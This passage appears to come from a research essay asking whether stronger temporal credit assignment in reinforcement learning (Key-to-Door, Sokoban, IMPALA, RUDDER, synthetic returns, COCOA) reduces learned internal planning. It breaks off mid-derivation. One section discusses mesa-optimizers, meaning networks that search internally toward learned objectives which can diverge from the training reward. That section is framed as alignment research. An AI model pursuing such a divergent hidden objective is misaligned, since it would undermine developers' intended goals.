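# Testing whether stronger credit assignment reduces learned internal planning

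## The question and the concepts it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Most such agents today are neural networks, and some learn to plan even though nobody built a planner into them. Before acting, the network represents a possible course of action in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) and evaluates where that course leads. It is not known why this happens. One conjecture is that agents learn to plan partly because the training algorithm often links late rewards poorly to early actions. If the conjecture holds, an algorithm that linked them better would produce agents that plan less.

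### A key now, a door later

Key-to-Door, a small game that goes back to *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), illustrates the issue. Researchers still use variants of it, such as the ten-cell corridor in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026). In the grid version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent starts in a five-by-five room and has 15 steps to fetch a key, which earns no reward. It then spends 90 steps in a second room gathering apples, each of which earns a reward, and ends with 15 steps in a third room with a door. Opening the door earns 10 points but is possible only if the agent took the key, so this reward comes roughly a hundred steps after the decision it depends on.

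An agent can learn to take the key in two ways. The first is that training strengthens the response directly. Early on, the agent picks up the key by chance in some episodes and earns ten extra points in them, so the algorithm raises the probability of whatever the agent did when the key was in view. After enough repetitions, the network maps the sight of a key to the action of fetching it, without needing to represent the door.

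Alternatively, the trained network may work out what to do as it acts. It represents a course of action (fetch the key, cross the apple room, open the door), predicts that this will earn ten points and that skipping the key will not, and moves towards the key because of those predictions. In that case, training has given the network some knowledge of keys and doors and a procedure for using that knowledge.

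Both agents earn the same score, and an observer could not tell them apart in the ordinary game, but they might behave differently if the game changed. For example, if the agent can see all three rooms from the start and a wall now seals off the door, a planning network could skip the key, while a network with only the trained response would probably keep fetching keys until further training weakened the habit.

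### Return, value and credit

The agent's rule of behaviour is its *policy*, written π: given what the agent has observed, it assigns a probability to each available action. Training tries to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over an episode. The *return* from step *t* is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step *T*, and most algorithms use a discounted version of it:

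$$R_t^{(\gamma)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. With γ = 0.99, as Hung and colleagues point out, a reward 100 steps away shrinks to about 1/e of its size, so the ten points behind the door are worth about 3.7 when the agent takes the key. With γ = 0.96, which they used for some agents, the same ten points shrink to less than 0.2. Designers accept this because giving distant, uncertain rewards less weight in the sum makes the training signal less noisy.

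The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t^{(\gamma)} \mid s_t = s\right]$$

An agent rarely knows this number. It learns a *value estimate*, a prediction that training keeps correcting against the rewards that actually arrive.

In its simplest form, the training step that turns returns into behaviour is

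$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t; \theta)\, R_t$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, h<sub>t</sub> for the network's internal summary of what it has observed so far, and R<sub>t</sub> for the undiscounted return. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action a<sub>t</sub> more probable, and the return sets how far to move in that direction. An action with a large return after it therefore gets a large push.

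Under this formula, the update to the key-taking action in Key-to-Door depends on all the reward that follows it, including reward from the apples. If luck with the apples changes the total by fifty points from one episode to the next, the ten points from the key are hard to detect. More generally, Hung and colleagues show that once the variance of the reward in the middle phase is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update falls in inverse proportion to it. Practical algorithms subtract a value estimate from the return to remove some of the noise, but the key's contribution is still hard to detect.

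*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of estimating, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Credit in this sense differs from value. An agent that crosses the apple room with the key in hand is in a valuable position at every step, but none of its steps there affects whether the door will open. The survey also notes that finding the best policy is not the same as solving credit assignment, since an agent can behave perfectly without estimating which of its actions were necessary. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good credit assignment, as it is of planning.

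Better credit assignment can determine whether an agent learns the game at all. Hung and colleagues tested an algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, that uses the agent's memory to assign credit across the delay. When the agent at the door retrieves a memory of the first room, the algorithm adds the value predicted at the door to the reward recorded at the time of that memory. In their main experiment, this agent learned to fetch the key, and none of the comparison agents did so reliably. When the apple reward varied little, however, even a plain recurrent network with γ = 1 and no external memory learned the task, which suggests that noisy credit was the obstacle. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports the same pattern with a different method. The standard agent gathered apples easily but did not learn to take the key consistently, while the agent with the added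 credit mechanism did. These results leave open whether the trained network takes the key because of a strengthened response or by planning.

### What counts as internal planning

The conjecture is about *model-free* agents. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish model-free from model-based algorithms by how they use experience. Model-free training uses it mainly to improve value estimates. Model-based training also fits a model that predicts the next state and reward, then uses that model to simulate experience. The label "model-free" describes what the designers built and doesn't determine what the trained network computes, because a large recurrent network may have enough capacity to learn how keys and doors behave without a built-in model.

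A definition of planning that required a separate model would rule out such a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a looser definition to report planning inside an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. *Internal planning* is this process when it takes place within the network's activations as the agent chooses an action.

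A network can anticipate the future and still fail this test. In the Temporal Value Transport agent, the value estimate in the first room responded most strongly to the pixels that showed the key. The network had therefore learned that seeing the key predicts later reward, but it could make that prediction without representing any course of action leading to the door. A network might also represent the whole route but choose its actions by some other means, in which case the agent would not be planning with that route. In addition to planning, *internal search* requires the network to consider more than one candidate plan and revise them, for instance by dropping a blocked route to the key and trying another.

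Planners also differ in when they plan. Alver and Precup describe *decision-time planning* as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The program typically runs its model forward from that state, compares the results, picks an action and discards the calculation. *Background planning* uses the model to improve stored value estimates for many states, well before the agent meets them, so that acting requires only a lookup. A background planner could simulate thousands of Key-to-Door episodes and store a high value for holding the key. The next time the agent saw a key, it would act on the stored value without looking ahead. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main attraction of decision-time planning is that behaviour can adapt quickly when the model is accurate. The planning network had this advantage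 when the wall went up in front of the door.

Internal planning here means only decision-time planning. Including background planning would confuse the question, because background planning is one way to assign credit. Pignatelli and colleagues list planning among the techniques that deep reinforcement learning uses to estimate an action's influence. A researcher who strengthened credit assignment this way would add planning to the training algorithm, yet the trained network could still do less planning itself when choosing actions.

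### Internal search and mesa-optimizers

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have a particular interest in whether networks learn to search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, since it doesn't search for anything.

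A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights for ones that do well on a *base objective*, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. If the trained network is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. It searches using its own *mesa-objective*, which no programmer specified and which only had to produce good results during training.

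The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A network that searches for paths to doors and one that searches for paths to red things earn identical rewards until a maze has blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The second network would then plan competently, but towards the red objects. The same mismatch could arise in Key-to-Door, because a search for ways to possess keys would do as well in training as a search for ways to open doors.

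Finding internal search in a network does not show that the network has an objective separate from the training reward. A mesa-optimizer, by definition, has both internal search and an explicitly represented objective used to rank the search's candidates, and finding the search does not establish that the objective exists. Even if both are present, the objective may match the reward in every environment the agent encounters. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

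In another of their examples, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light behave identically, but the timing of the reward gives information about which objective is right, because the reward comes with the light and not with the press. How well an algorithm uses this timing depends partly on credit assignment. Stronger credit assignment might therefore affect what a network searches for as well as whether it searches, and a fall in planning would not show what the network searches for.

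Knowing whether credit assignment affects learned planning could help predict when training will produce mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood, and that knowing them would help developers discourage it. The factors they discuss include the diversity of the task, the capacity of the network, its ability to store intermediate results and the training algorithm's bias towards simple solutions, but not the quality of credit assignment. Credit assignment would be a convenient factor if it mattered, because developers already have other reasons to improve it. It would matter less if the most capable agents turned out to have hand-coded planners.

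### The question in causal form

The conjecture makes a claim about cause and effect, and a test has to match it. Take one environment, one network architecture and one budget of training experience. Train some agents with weak credit assignment and others with strong credit assignment, change nothing else, and then measure how much planning the trained networks do. Writing C for the quality of credit assignment and P for the measured amount of planning, the quantity of interest is

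$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[P \mid do(C = \text{strong})] - \mathbb{E}[P \mid do(C = \text{weak})]$$

The notation *do* means that the experimenter sets C rather than finding agents that already differ in it. The averages are over independently trained agents. The conjecture predicts that Δ is negative.

Comparing existing agents will not yield this number. Looking ahead often helps in tasks with late rewards, so a survey across tasks could find more planning where credit assignment is harder even if neither caused the other. Agents also differ in skill. An agent that never learns to fetch the key has acquired neither the strengthened response nor a useful plan, so comparing it with a successful agent would mostly measure whether each had learned the game.

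Bush and colleagues leave to future work the question of how training factors, such as architecture and environment dynamics, affect the emergence of planning. No study found so far has measured internal planning while varying credit assignment and keeping the rest of training fixed.

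## Three predictions about credit assignment and planning

There are reasonable arguments that Δ, the change in planning when credit assignment improves, is negative, zero or positive. If planning makes up for weak credit assignment, as the conjecture holds, Δ should be negative (*substitution*). If the two solve different problems, Δ should be about zero (*independence*). If networks need good credit assignment to learn to plan, Δ should be positive (*complementarity*).

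### Substitution

Substitution grew out of online discussions in which alignment researchers asked why training would ever produce a mesa-optimizer. The most general argument there was that a weak learning algorithm can succeed at a hard task only by producing something more capable inside the network. The researcher who made it added that it was very unclear how much weight it deserved. Applied to credit assignment, the argument runs as follows:

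1. Some reward depends on actions the agent took much earlier.
2. A weak training algorithm links the two poorly, so the responses it strengthens directly leave much of this reward uncollected.
3. A network that works out consequences for itself can collect the rest, and training can find such a network.
4. Once better credit assignment lets direct responses collect the reward, training stops favouring planning.

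It follows that stronger credit assignment produces less planning.

Key-to-Door fits the first two premises but casts doubt on the third. Hung and colleagues' comparison agents had room to benefit from planning, but whatever they computed internally did not enable them to fetch the key reliably.

One likely reason is that the same update trains the whole network. If the return is too noisy to show that taking the key helped, it is also too noisy to show the value of a circuit whose output favored taking it. But because the network can reuse a planning circuit in every layout, episodes in any layout can improve it, whereas a response tied to one layout improves only through episodes in that layout. The circuit could also develop in easy layouts, where the door is next to the key, and then work in hard ones. Substitution is therefore most plausible when layouts vary and some rewards arrive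 early.

The fourth premise is also uncertain. Standard training does not penalise a network for computing more than it needs to, so an agent that learned to plan early in training might keep planning after direct responses became good enough.

Much of the forum discussion was about inner learners, not inner search. An inner learner is a network whose activations adapt to experience while its weights stay fixed. The usual example is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on many such rows, a recurrent network tries each machine in a new row and settles on the best one. It has to store information about past payouts, but it need not represent any sequence of future actions. Critics in the discussion objected that every good policy for this task keeps track of payouts, so success at it is almost no evidence of search. They are right, so evidence of inner learners cannot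 be counted as evidence of planning.

Researchers in the discussion suggested several reasons why an inner learner might form:

- Rewards may be so sparse that training is slow, and an inner learner could generate faster feedback for itself.
- The training algorithm's learning rate may be too low or badly suited to the situation.
- Training can change the weights only after the agent has acted, whereas activations can adapt during the episode.

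Only the point about sparse rewards clearly supports substitution. The learning rate is a separate setting from credit assignment, and even perfect credit assignment would come after the action.

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives four conditions for an inner learner to emerge. The agent's observations must correlate with reward and with its past actions, and the agent must have a memory and train on a distribution of tasks. Weak credit assignment is not one of the conditions. The post argues that ordinary training usually meets all four, so inner learners should be common however good or bad credit assignment is.

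The post's claims about planning are more tentative. It calls the behavioural evidence available at the time weak and relies more on a theoretical argument. An agent unsure which task it faces does best by judging each action on its expected results across the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. A network could do this by imagining a few likely tasks and predicting what each action would lead to, which resembles planning. But the post acknowledges that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the answer in one pass.

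### Independence

Under the independence prediction, improving credit assignment doesn't change how much an agent plans, because the novelty of the layouts determines that. Credit assignment works from rewards the agent has already received. If the agent meets a layout that never occurred in training, no past reward shows which action is right there. A planner can still find the right action by applying general knowledge, such as the fact that walls block movement, to the new layout.

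The independence prediction is weakest in assuming that only planning can cope with new layouts. Trained responses and value estimates also generalise. For example, an agent that has learned to approach keys in a thousand rooms will probably approach a key in a new room. Defending the prediction therefore requires a reason why knowledge of the environment's rules should generalise better than knowledge of values.

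Young (2024), in *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gives such a reason. His theorem compares two ways of using the same recorded transitions, D, in an environment without randomness and with a known reward function. Both begin with a set of candidate environments and try to narrow down the optimal action values, that is, the return the agent can expect from each action if it acts perfectly afterwards. The model-free learner keeps every candidate value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions:

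$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The equation requires an action's value to equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. The model-based learner first discards every candidate environment whose rules conflict with the data, and only then computes values for those that remain. Writing H<sub>B</sub>(D) for the value functions the model-free learner keeps and H<sub>M</sub>(D) for those the model-based learner keeps, Young proves that

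$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

The model-based learner never has more possibilities left than the model-free learner, and in some environments it has fewer by an arbitrarily large factor. Both have the same possibilities left if the rules could be any mapping from states and actions to next states, because then observing one transition gives a learner no information about the others.

Young's proof uses a combination lock. The agent enters a sequence of left and right moves, and the final state marks which moves were correct. Only a fully correct sequence is rewarded. With ten moves there are 1,024 possible codes. After one failed attempt, a learner that uses the rules can work out the whole code from the marks. For a learner that uses only values, every failed ending has a value of zero whichever moves it marks as correct, so the attempt rules out one code and leaves 1,023. A companion theorem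 extends this to agents that choose their own actions. For any number of episodes, Young can construct a lock on which the value learner very probably gets no reward in any of them, while a model-based learner succeeds in every episode after the first.

This supports independence because better credit assignment would not help the value learner. Its values already fit the recorded data exactly, and a failed attempt contains no reward to assign.

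*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with neural networks in three-by-three mazes. All agents trained on every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from mazes with two walls. The model-free agent was a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns action values from stored transitions. The model-based agents trained the same program on transitions that a learned model generated, either one step at a time or in ten-step sequences. An agent failed if, in any cell of a two-wall maze, most of its 30 training runs preferred a wrong move.

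When the data included every move in the two-wall mazes, all the agents succeeded. When it included only the moves along the path to the goal, the model-free agent failed and both model-based agents succeeded. In one two-wall maze, for example, the best move from the bottom middle cell was to the right, but moving up had been better in every one-wall maze. The model-based agents could work out what the moves missing from the data would do, because a move's outcome depends only on the agent's position and whether a wall is in the way. When the data covered only the moves from the cell farthest from the goal, only the agent with ten-step sequences succeeded.

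Every agent failed when there was no data from the two-wall mazes. This condition is the most relevant to the independence prediction, but the result does not contradict it, because these agents used background planning and the model never started from a two-wall maze. Young and colleagues expected planning at the moment of action to help here, but they did not test this.

Learning the rules does not always help, however. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that also had to predict the next state and reward in two simulated control tasks, Reacher and Thrower. With 1 to 100 training seeds (the random numbers that set up an episode), the extra task made generalisation worse. A gap between training and test performance appeared in Reacher, where the model-free agent had none, and the existing gap in Thrower grew. The agents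 did not plan with these predictions, so the result applies only to the first step towards planning. It suggests that an agent with few layouts to learn from may learn rules that fit only those layouts.

Young's agents also had a separate model trained to predict the next state, whereas an agent that learns to plan internally has to learn the rules from reward. MuZero, a planning program, similarly has a model that learns to predict only rewards, values and actions. Young considers it unclear whether such a limited training signal captures the full benefit of having a model, and cites studies in which extra signals helped MuZero learn from less data. A model-free agent may therefore gain less from planning than Young's results imply.

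The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* provides some evidence that model-free recurrent agents learn to plan implicitly in open-ended environments. All three predictions are consistent with this, since they disagree only about how better credit assignment would affect that planning.

### Complementarity

The independence prediction doesn't account for how an agent learns to plan. A model-free agent has to learn from reward how to represent the layout, predict where actions lead, compare the results and act on the comparison. A planning circuit is useful only once its parts work together, so early improvements to it have small effects on the return, which noise easily hides. If less noisy credit assignment makes these effects detectable, planning should form sooner or work better.

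*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay from an alignment forum, describes a similar difficulty. It argues that judging whether a computation was useful already takes sophisticated computation, which a system that has only begun to learn does not have. The essay also describes an early method called the bucket brigade, in which procedures that produced good results passed reward back to the procedures that had activated them. Useless procedures could get reward by activating useful ones, and this proved hard to fix.

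Neural networks largely avoid that failure, because backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the chosen action. But it does not determine whether the action caused a reward a hundred steps later. If the training algorithm gets that wrong, backpropagation passes the error on to every weight that contributed to the action, including those in a planning circuit.

Complementarity is almost certainly true in extreme cases, because an agent that never learns the task has no useful plan, but this is not very informative. The more interesting claim is that credit assignment still matters among agents that all learn the task. The argument for that claim has two weaknesses.

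Planning circuits may develop with little help from late rewards. As the essay points out, prediction gets feedback "for free", because what happens next shows directly how the prediction should change. An agent's value estimate is such a prediction. If learning to predict values, together with some early rewards, is enough to build the parts of a planner, better credit assignment for late rewards would add little.

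Cleaner credit also speeds up the learning of direct responses. When the algorithm subtracts a value estimate from the return, each update depends on how much better the episode went than expected. If an agent's direct responses already collect all the reward, it can't improve on them by planning, so reward no longer trains it to plan. Better credit assignment can therefore prevent planning, as in substitution, but only if direct responses can solve the task.

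### Ten layouts or twenty million

A simplified version of Key-to-Door shows when they can. The agent sees the whole map at the start and chooses one of four corridors. The walls leave only one corridor connected to a door, which is a hundred steps away and worth ten points. Apples on the way add noise to the return with a standard deviation σ of 50 points. Weak credit assignment leaves all of this noise in the training signal. Suppose strong credit assignment reduces its standard deviation to 5 points. Every agent trains for four million episodes.

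To store the right answer for one layout, training has to detect that the correct corridor earns ten points more than the others. If reliable detection means that this difference is four times its standard error, the agent must try each corridor

$$n = 2\left(\frac{4\sigma}{10}\right)^2$$

times. That is 800 tries under weak credit assignment and 8 under strong. With four corridors, a layout takes 3,200 episodes under weak credit assignment and 32 under strong.

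Suppose first that there are only ten fixed layouts. Agents with strong credit assignment store all ten answers in 320 episodes, and agents with weak credit assignment do so in 32,000, which is less than 1% of training. Under substitution, weak-credit agents should plan more between episodes 320 and 32,000, while they still lack the stored answers. By the end of training they have stored the answers too, so a difference would remain only if they kept a planner they no longer needed. Under independence, neither group should plan much, because no layout is new. Under complementarity, strong credit assignment might produce some planning early on, but stored answers soon yield as much reward as planning could, so Δ should end near zero.

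Suppose a generator draws each episode's layout from twenty million possibilities. At least 80% of them never appear in training, and most of the others appear only once, when the agent tries a single corridor. Stored answers cannot solve this task, however good the credit assignment is. The original conjecture still implies that Δ is negative, since the reward is as late and noisy as before. But the argument for it now works only if strong credit assignment teaches a shortcut that holds across layouts, such as choosing the corridor with the fewest visible walls. Otherwise, better credit assignment does not make direct responses sufficient. Under independence, both groups should plan heavily and to the same extent. Under complementarity, the strong-credit agents should plan sooner or better, so Δ should be positive, at least until the weak-credit agents catch up.

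Neither case is ideal for finding substitution. By the same arithmetic, four million episodes are enough to store answers for about 1,250 layouts under weak credit assignment and about 125,000 under strong. Substitution is most likely to appear when the number of layouts is between those two figures. With 10,000 layouts, for example, strong-credit agents can store every answer in 8% of their training episodes, while weak-credit agents would need eight times as many episodes as they have.

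These figures treat all layouts as unrelated. A real network would generalise between similar layouts and need fewer episodes. It would also need correct responses at many positions within each layout, because an agent that sometimes acts at random does not always follow the same path. Both effects would move the boundaries, so an experimenter would have to measure where the boundaries fall.

### Observations that would separate the predictions

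The clearest evidence for substitution would come from the middle range. If weak-credit agents in that range choose the right corridor about as often as strong-credit agents but plan more, they are using planning in place of stored answers.

Generated layouts are better for telling independence from complementarity. An experimenter would test both groups on layouts absent from training. If both groups planned equally, the result would favour independence, and if the group with strong credit assignment planned more, it would favour complementarity.

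Measuring planning throughout training would also help. If both groups reach the same level of planning but the strong-credit group reaches it earlier, credit assignment affects how quickly planning forms but not its final level. If planning appears in the strong-credit group and then fades while the score holds steady, direct responses have probably replaced it.

An experimenter could also lengthen the reward delay under weak credit assignment while keeping the layouts and planning depth fixed. Planning should then increase under substitution, stay the same under independence, and decrease or appear later under complementarity.

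A Δ near zero in one environment would be weak evidence for independence, because substitution and complementarity could cancel out. Repeating the comparison with 10, 10,000 and twenty million layouts would help reveal any cancellation, since substitution should be strongest in the middle range and complementarity should be strongest with the generated layouts.

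## Strengthening credit assignment while holding the rest of training fixed

Each of these comparisons needs a treatment that strengthens credit assignment and leaves the rest of training unchanged. The training settings that Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent are a sensible baseline, because an agent trained with them learned to plan.

### How credit reaches an early action

Bush and colleagues trained their agent, a recurrent convolutional network, for 250 million steps on 900,000 Sokoban levels. It solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. They used IMPALA, a training system that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues introduced in *IMPALA* (2018). Copies of the agent play the game and send short stretches of play, called *unrolls*, to a central learner, which updates the network. Each unroll in the Sokoban agent's training lasted 20 steps.

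The learner trains the policy and the value estimate V together. Both updates use the *temporal-difference error*, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than V predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If V did not anticipate the reward behind the door in Key-to-Door, opening the door produces an error of about ten points. The learner adds up the errors in the unroll to get a target for V:

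$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Here n is the number of steps from t to the end of the unroll, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later errors count. This form holds when the copy that played the game and the learner have the same policy. The full method, V-trace, multiplies the terms by correction factors because the copy's policy is often slightly out of date. The learner then changes the policy in the direction

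$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t;\theta)\,\left[r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V(s_t)\right]$$

The bracketed term estimates the action's *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state.

Bush and colleagues set both γ and λ to 0.97. The discount γ alone shrinks a reward 100 steps away to 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.05, of its size. At that distance, the ten points behind the door would be worth about half a point when the agent takes the key. This loss would remain even if V were perfect.

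The setting of λ matters when V is wrong. If an unexpected reward arrives 19 steps after an action, at the far end of the unroll, its error has a weight of (0.97 × 0.97)<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.31, in the value target and 0.32 in the policy update, where one factor of λ drops out. Only the first action in an unroll has 19 steps after it. The last action gets a single error, and actions get 10.5 on average.

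Errors after the end of the unroll have no weight. Beyond that point, only the value estimate V carries credit. Taking the key gets some credit if V at the end of the unroll is higher with the key than without it, and none if V is the same. V has to learn this difference from later unrolls. For a reward 100 steps away, the value estimate at step 100 learns from the reward, the estimate at step 80 learns from the one at step 100, and so on back to step 20. Credit passes through at least five value estimates, and an error in any of them can distort it. Sokoban is less demanding because the agent also earns a reward for each box it pushes onto a target.

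A further difficulty is that the Sokoban agent computes its policy and value estimate from the same activations. A network that learns to look ahead can probably predict returns better, which improves the credit assigned to its actions. Planning could therefore cause better credit assignment as well as result from it. Treatments that calculate credit outside the agent's network avoid most of this problem.

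Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in two recurrent agents of other sizes and in a network without recurrence. They trained all of them with the same scheme, so the results do not show whether planning depends on the credit-assignment settings.

### Changing the settings of the existing algorithm

The simplest treatment is to change λ. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyse this choice using a very similar estimate of the advantage:

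$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

When λ is 0, the estimate is the next error, which has little noise but is biased wherever V is wrong. When λ is 1, the value estimates in the middle of the sum cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(s<sub>t</sub>). This removes the bias caused by errors in V but includes all the noise of the later rewards. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, so raising λ doesn't always improve credit assignment.

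The 20-step unrolls also limit how far back λ can assign credit. Raising λ from 0.97 to 1 increases the weight of the most distant error from 0.31 to 0.56, but a reward 100 steps away still has no direct effect. The advantage of raising λ is that it leaves the objective, network and data alone.

Lengthening the unroll extends the reach of credit assignment, but it has three side effects. The first is that the network can learn to keep information for longer, because the learner trains its memory by passing gradients back through the unroll. Longer memory might help the network plan, however good the credit assignment is. An experimenter can prevent this side effect by calculating returns over 80 steps while still cutting the gradient through memory every 20 steps.

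The second side effect of longer unrolls is fewer updates. The Sokoban agent trained on 16 unrolls of 20 steps per update, or 320 steps of play, for about 780,000 updates in total. With 16 unrolls of 80 steps, the same amount of play would give about 195,000 updates. Using four unrolls of 80 steps keeps the number of updates the same, but the steps in each update come from fewer episodes.

The third is that the data become more outdated, because a copy of the agent keeps the same policy for a whole unroll. V-trace then gives distant errors less weight. Espeholt and colleagues explain that the product of the correction factors between two steps determines how much an error at the later step affects the value target at the earlier one. If every factor were 0.98, an error 20 steps away would keep 67% of its weight and an error 80 steps away only 20%, even with λ at 1.

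Raising the discount factor γ makes late rewards count for more, which changes the objective. Suppose an agent can have one point now or ten points in 100 steps. With γ = 0.97, the ten points are worth about 0.5, so the agent should take the one point. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 3.7, so it should wait. An agent trained with the higher γ has more reason to look far ahead, so if it planned more, the cause could be the new objective.

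Schulman and colleagues instead take the undiscounted return as the true objective and treat discounting by γ as a way to reduce noise, though it adds bias. On this view, a higher γ does improve credit assignment, but it still changes which behaviour training favours and what the value estimate has to predict. A higher γ may not help in practice either. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* notes that a high discount factor is not generally an advantage in Key-to-Door, because it also lets in more noise from the apples.

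### Moving late rewards to earlier steps

Other methods keep the usual update but change the rewards it works with. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do this by *reward redistribution*. A separate recurrent network reads an episode and predicts its total return after every step. The change in the prediction becomes the new reward for that step:

$$\tilde r_t = g(s_{0:t}, a_{0:t}) - g(s_{0:t-1}, a_{0:t-1})$$

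where g is the prediction from everything up to that step. Suppose the agent opens the door whenever it has the key. Once g has learned this, its prediction rises by ten points when the agent takes the key, so the reward for the door arrives at that moment. The new rewards add up to the final prediction, and the method corrects for any difference between this and the actual return.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing reward within episodes preserves the optimal policies if every episode's return stays the same. In an optimal redistribution, the expected reward at each step is the difference between consecutive action values of the original task. No action then changes the expected reward of any later step, so an action's value can be estimated by averaging its immediate reward alone. They report that their method learned artificial tasks with delayed rewards exponentially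 faster than methods based on temporal-difference errors. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in games with late rewards.

The method depends on how well g learns. It can fail to credit an early action if a late state already shows everything that determines the return. For example, if the state at the door shows the agent holding the key, g may not predict the ten points until then, in which case taking the key gets no credit.

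*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* adds rewards instead of redistributing them. Its agent stores a representation of every state in the episode so far, and an extra network learns to predict the current reward from them by minimising

$$\Big(r_t - b(s_t) - g(s_t)\,\big[c(s_0) + c(s_1) + \dots + c(s_{t-1})\big]\Big)^2$$

The function b predicts the part of the reward that depends on the current state, and c(s<sub>k</sub>) estimates how much an earlier state contributed. The gate g, which is unrelated to the prediction in RUDDER, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines when past contributions matter. During training, the agent receives the reward

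$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$$

A state that usually leads to a later reward thus earns something immediately. In Key-to-Door, c rises sharply when the agent takes the key.

This method is especially relevant because it has been tested in IMPALA, the system that trained the Sokoban agent. One test used a version of Catch in which the agent moves a paddle to catch 20 falling balls and receives all its points at the end. The agent with synthetic returns reached a perfect score after 60 million steps, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 out of 20 after 200 million. On the Atari game Skiing, which also gives its main reward at the end, the agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in fewer than 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best earlier agent.

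As a treatment, however, the method has a serious drawback, because the best policy for the new reward may not be the best for the original one. α and β set the balance between two objectives, and in the Skiing experiment β was 0, so the agent trained only on synthetic returns. The method also assumes that past states contribute to only a few later rewards, and its results on Skiing varied substantially between training runs.

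In Temporal Value Transport, the method with which Hung and colleagues solved Key-to-Door, retrieving a memory of step t<sub>1</sub> at a much later step t<sub>3</sub> changes the return for the earlier step to

$$R'_{t_1} = r_{t_1} + \gamma V(s_{t_1+1}) + \alpha V(s_{t_3})$$

where α sets how much the later value estimate counts. In the first room of Key-to-Door, this return had a variance almost a hundred times lower than that of the ordinary undiscounted return.

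The Sokoban agent has no such memory, so an experimenter would have to add one to both groups, and that memory might itself help the agent plan. The method can also give earlier actions credit they do not deserve. On tasks without long delays, the agent with value transport mostly matched the same agent without it but did slightly worse on one. The earlier and later steps must also be in the same unroll, as the synthetic-returns paper points out, so the treatment would bring in the side effects of long unrolls.

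### Crediting actions for their contribution

A different approach is to estimate whether the agent would still have received a reward if it had acted differently. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, introduced a family of such methods called COCOA. It gives each action a contribution coefficient:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p^{\pi}(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

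Here u is a rewarding outcome, such as the door opening. The numerator is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the outcome followed. The denominator is the probability of that action in state s without conditioning on the outcome.

Suppose an agent takes the key in a quarter of its episodes. The key was taken in every episode in which the door opened, so the coefficient of taking it is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. The coefficient of leaving it is 0/0.75 − 1 = −1. Apples are equally common with and without the key, so for them both coefficients are 0. The policy update multiplies each later reward by its coefficient:

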